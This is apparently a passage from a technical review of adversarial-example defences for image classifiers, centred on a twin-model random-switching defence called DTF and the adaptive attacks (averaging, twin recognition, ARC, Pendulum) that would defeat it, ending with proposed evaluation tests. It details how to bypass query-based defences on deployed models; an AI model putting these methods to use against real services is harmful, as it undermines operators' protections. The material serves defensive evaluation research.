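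These examples require inputs of different classes that an attacker can make identical. If there are no such inputs, a perfect deterministic classifier exists and randomness cannot improve on it. This is probably nearly true of ordinary photographs at the usual perturbation bounds, because people still recognise the altered pictures correctly. For DTF, it is more useful to ask how much an operator can gain by choosing randomly between two imperfect networks it already has.

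### Attackers who copy the classifiers

An early answer came from work on spam and malware. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) study an adversary who trains a copy of a system on its outputs. They prove that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from data, the adversary can efficiently copy it to any desired accuracy.

A random choice between two classifiers makes the copy imperfect. If the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the first answers with probability p, even the best copy differs from the system's answers on a share

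Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

The robustness two models can add is largest with an even split between them, but it is small when both are accurate. DTF's preferred twins disagree on between 0.5% and 11.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images, so with an even split, a perfect copy of f would disagree with the system on at most 5.9% of those images.

Vorobeychik and Li then ask which p is best for a defender who wants to make copying harder but also wants few mistakes. The best choice is either an even split or the better classifier alone, so the odds do not shift gradually as that classifier's lead grows. The even split is better when the disagreement Δ, multiplied by the weight the defender puts on preventing copying, exceeds the difference in error rates multiplied by the remaining weight.

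The answer also depends on the attack. If the adversary crafts one input to get past one of the classifiers, an even split is always best, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. More accurate classifiers agree more often, so they give less protection against this attack. If the adversary tampers with inputs indiscriminately, the defender should usually use the better classifier alone. In tests on Enron emails, randomising between two filters that used different features made copying less accurate, but the advantage faded as the filters learned from more emails.

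The formula 1 − Δ/2 is probably too pessimistic for adversarial images, because it assumes that an image crafted against one network fools the other as often as the two agree on clean images. Small changes aimed at one network often fail on another, even when the two almost always agree on clean images.

### Five cases for two models

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* avoids this assumption by considering which changes fool which model. With two models, each picture falls into one of only five cases. For each case, the table gives the chance of a wrong answer when f answers with probability p, and the share of pictures in an invented example.

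| What the attacker can do within the bound | Chance of a wrong answer | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but never both with one change | The larger of p and 1 − p | 10% |
| Fool both models with one change | 1 | 74% |
| Fool only f | p | 6% |
| Fool only h | 1 − p | 2% |
| Fool neither | 0 | 8% |

Call the pictures in the top row split pictures, and their share S. The risk of f alone, η₁, is 0.10 + 0.74 + 0.06 = 0.90, and the risk of h alone, η₂, is 0.86. Theorem 1 of the paper states that an even split does better than both models exactly when

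S > |η₁ − η₂|,

and that the risk is then

½ × (η₁ + η₂ − S).

Here S is 0.10 and the difference between the risks is 0.04, so an even split lowers the risk to ½ × (0.90 + 0.86 − 0.10) = 0.83, three percentage points below the risk of h alone. If S were only 0.03, with the same two risks, the even split would have a risk of 0.865, and the operator would do better to use h for everything.

As in Vorobeychik and Li's model, an uneven split is never the only best choice. Each entry in the middle column is linear in p from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1, so the total is lowest at p = 0, 1/2 or 1. In the example, the risk is 0.836 when f answers 40% of queries and 0.844 when it answers 60%.

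This seems to contradict the game that Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati used to set the odds of using each of several networks, in which a 60–40 split beat an even one. Their attacker, however, uses one method on every picture, while the attacker here picks the best change for each picture.

The 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extends the calculation to any number of models. The risk of a mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the expected matching penny gap. For each picture, the gap is the combined probability of all the models that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the highest combined probability of models they could fool together with a single change. With an even split between two models, the gap is 1/2 for split pictures and 0 for all others, so the example again gives 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83.

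### At best, half the risk

A split picture is one on which the attacker can fool either model, so S cannot exceed the smaller of the two risks. If S equals the smaller risk, the formula gives half the larger risk, which is the best two models can achieve. If one model's risk is more than twice the other's, the operator should therefore use only the better model. In the example, the limit is 0.45, but reaching it would require every picture on which h is vulnerable to be split.

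The limit falls slowly as the operator adds models. If k models all have a risk of 1, a random choice among them cannot have a risk below 1/k. A random choice also never has a higher risk than the worst model, whereas an average of the models' logits can be easier to fool than any of them.

Real pairs fall far short of the limit, even when trained for the purpose. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* proposes BARRE, a method that adversarially trains one network, then copies it and trains the copy on adversarial examples made for the pair. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031, a single ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 48.7%, and a random choice between two had 50.5%. The risk fell from 0.513 to 0.495, while the limit for two equally robust networks would be about 0.26. If the second network was as robust as the first, only about 4% of the pictures were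 split. With four networks, robust accuracy was 52.1%.

### Twins with no robustness of their own

DTF starts from a much weaker position, because Farshadfar and colleagues did not adversarially train either twin. When Pinot and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with full knowledge of its weights and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031, its accuracy fell from 88% to zero. The risks of f and h are therefore probably both close to 1. If they are exactly 1, every picture is either split or open to a shared change, and the risk of an even split is 1 − S/2:

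| Pictures with a change that fools both twins | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

The risk cannot fall below one half, and it can reach one half only if no allowed change to any picture fools both twins. This condition is much stricter than low transfer. Abdelnabi and Fritz's four networks resisted one another's adversarial examples but not an attack on all four at once, so a random choice among them would have a risk of almost 1.

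A rough calculation suggests why split pictures are rare among ordinary networks. Pinot and colleagues found that attacks with an ℓ2 bound of 0.4 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Suppose the same is true of both twins, and that their margins change linearly with gradients at right angles. The attacker can then fool both with a change of at most √2 × 0.4, or about 0.57. That is well within a bound of 0.8, the largest in those tests. The gradients would have to be more than 120° apart to rule out a shared change within this bound, but those of two independently trained ResNet-20s are about 82° apart.

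DTF's twins may well have even more in common, because h starts as a copy of f and may keep many of its weaknesses, as Song and colleagues' retrained copies did. The similarity term may offset some of this, but high transfer between f and h is still plausible. Farshadfar and colleagues did not measure transfer or run an attack that used both models' weights.

### The twins' claim is about queries

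A defender of DTF can reply that it was never claimed to reduce adversarial risk. The definition of adversarial risk assumes that the attacker already has the best change, whereas DTF is meant to force the attacker to use many queries to find it.

The two quantities can differ completely. If h's margin is always 0.06 below f's, every change that fools f also fools h, so there are no split pictures and adding h does not lower the adversarial risk. But the gap still makes a query attacker's gradient estimates noisy. DTF's results against NES are therefore compatible with an adversarial risk close to 1.

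The theories above do not fill this gap. Vorobeychik and Li assume that the adversary can collect unlimited data. Pinot and colleagues introduce their penalty partly to represent limited queries, but the penalty for a picture is the same whether the attacker needed ten queries or 10,000. A theorem that supported DTF's claim would have to set a lower bound on the number of queries needed to find an adversarial example.

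Adversarial risk still matters to an operator because it determines what an attacker has gained once the search is over. A change that fools both twins works on every submission, whichever model answers. If the change fools only one twin, the protection holds only when the attacker is limited to a single try.

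## Attacks that take the defence into account

Farshadfar and colleagues report no adaptive attack on DTF, that is, no attack designed with knowledge of the defence. They ran NES and Bandits as if the attacker believed a single model was answering. Anyone who sends the same picture a few times will see two different lists of scores, although Farshadfar and colleagues argue that an attacker will not detect the alternation because both twins are accurate.

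Other teams have measured adaptive attacks on noise defences, defences that alter the scores, and other random ensembles. Any figure for DTF's twins is inferred from those results or from arithmetic.

### Averaging repeated answers

The standard attack on a random defence is the averaging attack, also called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker sends each picture k times and averages the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues added averaging to Square Attack and ran it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

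| Repeats (k) | Query budget | RND, noise 0.01 | Boundary defence | Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 56.8%, 48 | 56.5%, 56 | 36.3%, 10 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 77.4%, 683 | 66.4%, 662 | 41.2%, 101 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 82.7%, 1,829 | 69.9%, 2,380 | 42.5%, 362 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 89.8%, 310 | 66.2%, 500 | 43.1%, 92 |
| 25 | Probably 10,000 | 97.0%, 1,264 | 87.2%, 958 | 75.7%, 889 |

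The first three rows come from one test, in which the attacker always had 1,000 steps. Success against RND rose from 56.8% to 82.7%, but the attacker with ten repeats also had ten times as many queries. In a separate test (fourth row), Square Attack with 10,000 queries and no repeats succeeded on 89.8% of pictures and needed far fewer queries on average, which suggests that the extra queries mattered more than the averaging.

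The last row is better evidence for averaging. With 25 repeats, the attack did much better against boundary defence and Random Logit Scaling than the plain attack had with 10,000 queries. The team doesn't state the query budget for this test. Success against RND fell to 92.8% with 50 repeats and 83.7% with 100, as expected if the budget was fixed and more repeats left fewer steps. The jump between 10 and 25 repeats is surprisingly large, and the two tests used different numbers of images, so 25 may not be the best choice.

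RND slows Square Attack but rarely stops it when the attacker uses 25 repeats. Without a defence, the attack broke every picture, using an average of 115 queries. With RND and 25 repeats, it broke 97% of pictures, using 11 times as many queries on average. The last row also undermines the claim that Random Logit Scaling stops attacks instead of postponing them. That claim rests on a success rate that stayed near 45% as the query budget grew, but the attacker in that test was not averaging.

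Averaging should work on twins too, since the gap between their scores behaves like noise, but it barely helps when a change to the picture has a small effect. Suppose again that h's margin is 0.06 below f's and that a change lowers both by 0.005. An attacker who gets a single answer for each version of the picture judges the change correctly 75% of the time, and averaging 25 answers for each version raises this only to about 76%. If the change lowers both margins by 0.02, an attacker who averages 25 answers is right about 99% of the time.

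### Telling the twins apart

Two fixed models can give only two different answers to the same picture. If each model answers half of the queries, k submissions reveal both answers with probability

1 − 2^(1−k),

because the attacker misses one only if the same model answers every time. The probability is 50% for two submissions, 94% for five and 99% for eight. On average, the attacker needs three submissions to see both answers.

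Twins hide the margins less well than continuous noise does. With RND, the answer to the same picture changes slightly with each query and the attacker never sees the noiseless answer, so estimating it ten times as precisely takes 100 times as many queries. With twins, the attacker knows both margins exactly after seeing each twin's answer once.

In the earlier example of two queries, the twins gave the original picture margins of 0.80 and 0.74, and the altered one 0.795 and 0.735. An attacker who has seen all four values can pair the two higher margins and the two lower ones, which gives the correct slope of −0.5 for both models. Seeing all four values takes six queries on average, while averaging took about 144 just to reduce the noise to the size of the slope.

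Matching becomes unreliable when a step changes the margins by more than the gap between the twins, as Square Attack's large early squares often do. But the attacker can avoid matching by using the lower of the two margins, which is a fixed function of the picture and falls below zero when either twin gives the wrong label. Square Attack can therefore minimise it as usual, using three queries per picture instead of one. If the attack otherwise went as it does against a single network, its average would rise from 115 queries to about 345.

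A stronger attack is possible when the steps are small. Once the attacker knows both twins' margins for one picture, they can usually tell from a single answer which twin handled the next picture, because the new margin will be close to that twin's previous margin. They can then attack h alone and discard every answer from f, which doubles the number of queries.

That would weaken DTF's results considerably. An attacker who could always recognise h would get about 500 useful answers from a budget of 1,000 queries. Without a defence, Bandits succeeded on 84% of pictures with an average of 158 queries, so at least 68% of its successes took fewer than 500. If h is as easy to attack as f, Bandits would succeed on at least 57% of pictures, compared with the 35% that Farshadfar and colleagues measured. For NES, the same calculation gives at least 27%, compared with a measured 20%.

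The special DTF loss probably makes the twins easier to recognise. An attacker sees a score for every class, not just the margin, and the loss trains h to give a different list of scores from f. In the earlier cat example, both twins gave a margin of 0.46, but f ranked dog second and h ranked ship second, so an attacker could tell from a single set of scores which twin had answered.

Recognition fails if the service rounds its scores so coarsely that both twins return the same list. But then the defence can't mislead an ordinary attacker either, because it relies on a difference between the twins' scores.

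A similar weakness affects the randomised version of Dashed Line Defence. Fu and colleagues describe this version as easier to bypass than the fixed one and use it only for their theory. The two versions did about equally well in their tests, but none of the attacks they used relied on repeating a query.

### Hiding the alternation

Farshadfar and colleagues suggest two ways to keep an attacker from working out which model is answering, but did not test either. One is to add a little noise to the outputs. They require the noise to be small enough to preserve the differences between the twins, but noise that small will not hide which twin answered.

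With a gap of 0.06 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in the margin, the answers form two clusters 12 standard deviations apart. An attacker who draws a line halfway between them will put about one answer in a billion in the wrong cluster. Noise of 0.03 would put 16% of the answers on the wrong side, but it would also distort customers' scores and sometimes change the label when the margin is small. The defence would then depend largely on noise, which an operator can add to a single model.

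The other suggestion is to use more than two models. With m equally likely models, an attacker who can recognise one of them gets a useful answer from one query in m on average. Five models would therefore raise the number of queries the Square Attack needs from 115 to about 575, which is still within DTF's budget of 1,000. The memory the operator needs for weights would grow at about the same rate, to five times that of a single model, and the team expects later models to be less accurate and less different from one another.

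Using one model more often than the other does not help the defence much. If f answers 90% of queries, an attacker must submit the same input about ten times on average to see both models' answers. But the attacker can target f alone and ignore the occasional answer from the other model, which adds only about 11% to the number of queries.

The operator could instead choose between f and h by hashing the picture together with a secret key. The same picture would then always get the same answer, so the attacker would learn nothing from exact repeats. However, changing one pixel value by 1/255 would trigger a new choice of model while barely affecting each model's scores, so the attacker could send near-copies instead. Some adversarial examples would also become more useful, because a picture that fools only h would get the wrong label every time if the hash assigned it to h.

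A detector such as Blacklight would catch near-copies, but it would bring in the storage and false alarms that DTF's designers wanted to avoid.

### Resubmission and shared examples

If either twin is equally likely to answer each query, an example that fools only one of them succeeds about half of the time, and submitting it five times gives about a 97% chance of at least one success. For an attacker who needs only one wrong label, such an example is nearly as useful as one that fools both twins.

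An attacker who needs the example to work every time can use the higher of the two margins instead of the lower, since the higher one falls below zero only when both twins are wrong. They can also start from an example that fools h and continue until it fools f as well, which may often take no extra work if h still has f's weaknesses. To check the result, they can submit it five times, because an example that fools only one twin would get five wrong labels in a row only 3% of the time.

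### Attacking the members in turn

An evaluator who has the weights of both models does not need to estimate anything from queries. The obvious attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) on the average of the two models' losses, which Pinot and colleagues used to test their own random pair. Because this attack optimises only the average, it can miss adversarial examples that exist.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove with two linear classifiers that an attack on the average loss can miss adversarial examples. In one dimension, let f(x) = 1 + x and h(x) = 1 − x, where a positive value is correct. Both are right at x = 0. If the attacker may move by up to 2, a step to 2 fools h and a step to −2 fools f, so either step halves the expected accuracy. But the gradients of the two losses cancel at x = 0, so an attack on the average loss that starts there never moves, and the pair appears perfectly robust.

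Their alternative is called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It takes the models one at a time, starting with the one that answers most often, and repeats these steps:

1. Treat the current model as linear near the picture and find the closest boundary with another class.
2. Add a push towards that boundary to the change built up so far. If the boundary is within reach, make the push just strong enough to cross it.
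3. Shrink the result to the permitted step size and keep it within the overall bound.
4. Accept the new change only if it doesn't raise the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble, then go on to the next model.

For linear classifiers with two classes, ARC is certain to find an adversarial example if one exists and every model is right to begin with. It may not find the one that fools the most models. For neural networks it is only an approximation, but a far better one than PGD on the average loss. These are the robust accuracies that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031:

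| Defence | PGD on the average loss | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 42.4% |
| Random pair, method of Pinot and colleagues | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Random choice among three DVERGE networks | 43.4% | 14.9% |

The pair was 15 points more robust than a single network when both were attacked with PGD, but 1.7 points less robust when both were attacked with ARC. The paper overstates the second difference by comparing the pair's 40.7% under ARC with the single network's 45.7% under PGD, since ARC is also more effective than PGD against the single network.

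The pair fails because its second network resists examples made for the first but has a robust accuracy of zero against attacks on itself. In the evaluation, this network answered about a tenth of the queries, a share chosen to do well against PGD. Under ARC, the best choice was to use the first network for every query. Adding ten random restarts to PGD did not lower the pair's robust accuracy, which rose to 63.0%. When the first network answered at least 80% of queries, attacking that network alone worked better than attacking the average of the two.

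DVERGE is a training method that gives each network in a group different weaknesses. Each of the three networks trained this way was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others, so their weaknesses seemed to differ. If an attacker could fool only one network at a time, a random choice among the three would keep about two thirds of its accuracy. Under the ARC attack, its accuracy was 14.9%, which means that an average of about 2.6 of the three networks were wrong on each input.

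ARC also did far better than PGD against a group trained with TRS, which encourages different gradients and smooth losses. ARC's advantage was smaller against the method of Pang and colleagues. None of the three methods produced individually robust networks.

An attacker who can only query DTF cannot run ARC on the real twins, but could sort the answers by twin, train one substitute on each set and run ARC on the substitutes. This might work poorly if the substitutes do not match the twins closely, but DTF was not designed to stop attackers who use substitutes.

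ARC is also relevant to query attacks, because an attacker who averages the twins' answers is optimising a blend of the two models, much as PGD on the average loss does. If averaging fails, an attack on the lower of the twins' margins may still succeed.

### Changing direction

Defences that show the attacker a false trend, such as AAA, call for a different adaptive attack. Dashtbani and colleagues used the Pendulum attack against AAA's sine form. After k steps without an improvement, the attacker starts accepting changes that raise the reported margin instead of lower it, then switches back after another k failures.

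On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 protected by AAA, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.8% of pictures, with an average of 115 queries. Pendulum raised the success rate to 74.9% when it switched after 5 failures and to 81.4% when it switched after 10. The average number of queries rose to 2,370 and 2,946 respectively, still well below the budget of 10,000.

Fu and colleagues describe the same tactic and compare it with three others. "Explore" has a fixed probability of accepting a change that looks worse, and in "anneal" this probability falls as the attack goes on. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet WideResNet-50 under each version of Square Attack, with 2,500 queries per picture. The undefended network labelled all of these pictures correctly.

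| Defence | Standard | Explore | Anneal | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 36.4% | 58.1% | 5.9% |
| RND, noise 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| AAA, first form | 73.4% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine form | 52.4% | 55.8% | 55.9% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defence | 72.3% | 64.8% | 60.9% | 71.9% |

The first form of AAA looks like the best of these defences against the standard attack, but it is the worst against the reversing attacker. Dashed Line Defence is more robust, although annealing lowers its accuracy by 11 points. Annealing is a poor attack on the undefended network, so an evaluator who chose attacks by their strength against that network would have left it out.

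Reversing direction would probably not help against twins, since their outputs show no consistent false trend. Accepting some changes that look worse might help, because Square Attack can get stuck when one unusually low score from h becomes the score that later changes must beat. The attacker could also measure the current picture again before each comparison, which would take one extra query per step.

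In Gradient Confusion's tests on an ImageNet vision transformer, two versions of Square Attack meant to adapt to the defence succeeded less often than the plain version. Javeri and colleagues added averaging in one and Pendulum in the other, using k = 10 for both. Averaging succeeded on 24.0% of pictures and Pendulum on 30.1%. They report 30.1% as the worst case, although plain Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8% with the same network and defence.

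Averaging could not have helped here because Gradient Confusion always gives the same answer to the same picture, so nine of every ten repeated queries were wasted. The team rightly points out that averaging removes noise but not a fixed bias. This explains why the attack failed, but one designed to exploit the bias might still succeed. Pendulum was a fairer test of AAA on the same network, raising the attack success rate from 26.7% to 40.5%.

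### Tests for a twin defence

These results suggest a set of tests for DTF or any similar defence. An evaluator with both sets of weights could run all of them, and they would take little compute on the small networks used in the DTF experiments.

1. Attack f alone, h alone and the alternating pair with the same methods and total budgets, up to at least 10,000 queries. The methods should include Square Attack and a decision-based attack.
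2. Replace h with an ordinary network trained from different random weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend a similar baseline for random ensembles of adversarially trained networks. In their tests, choosing among eight such networks improved robust accuracy by less than three points.
3. Run the averaging attack with several values of k, including 1, and hold the total number of queries fixed. Otherwise a larger budget can pass for a better attack.
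4. Resubmit each picture until both answers appear, then attack the lower margin and, separately, the higher one. If the operator plans to add noise to the outputs, the attacker should have to sort the noisy answers.
5. Submit each finished adversarial example one, two and five times, and report how many fool f, h and both.
6. Run ARC on the two sets of weights, using the same odds as the deployed system, to find out how many pictures have a change that fools both twins.
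7. Train one substitute for each twin on the answers to queries, and test whether examples made for the substitutes fool the real pair.

For each budget, the main result should be the highest success rate from any query attack, including the plain ones. ARC's result should be reported separately beside it, because ARC needs the weights. The fourth test is probably the hardest for DTF. If an attacker can sort the answers and needs only two or three times as many queries as against f alone, the second model provides no protection beyond that increase.
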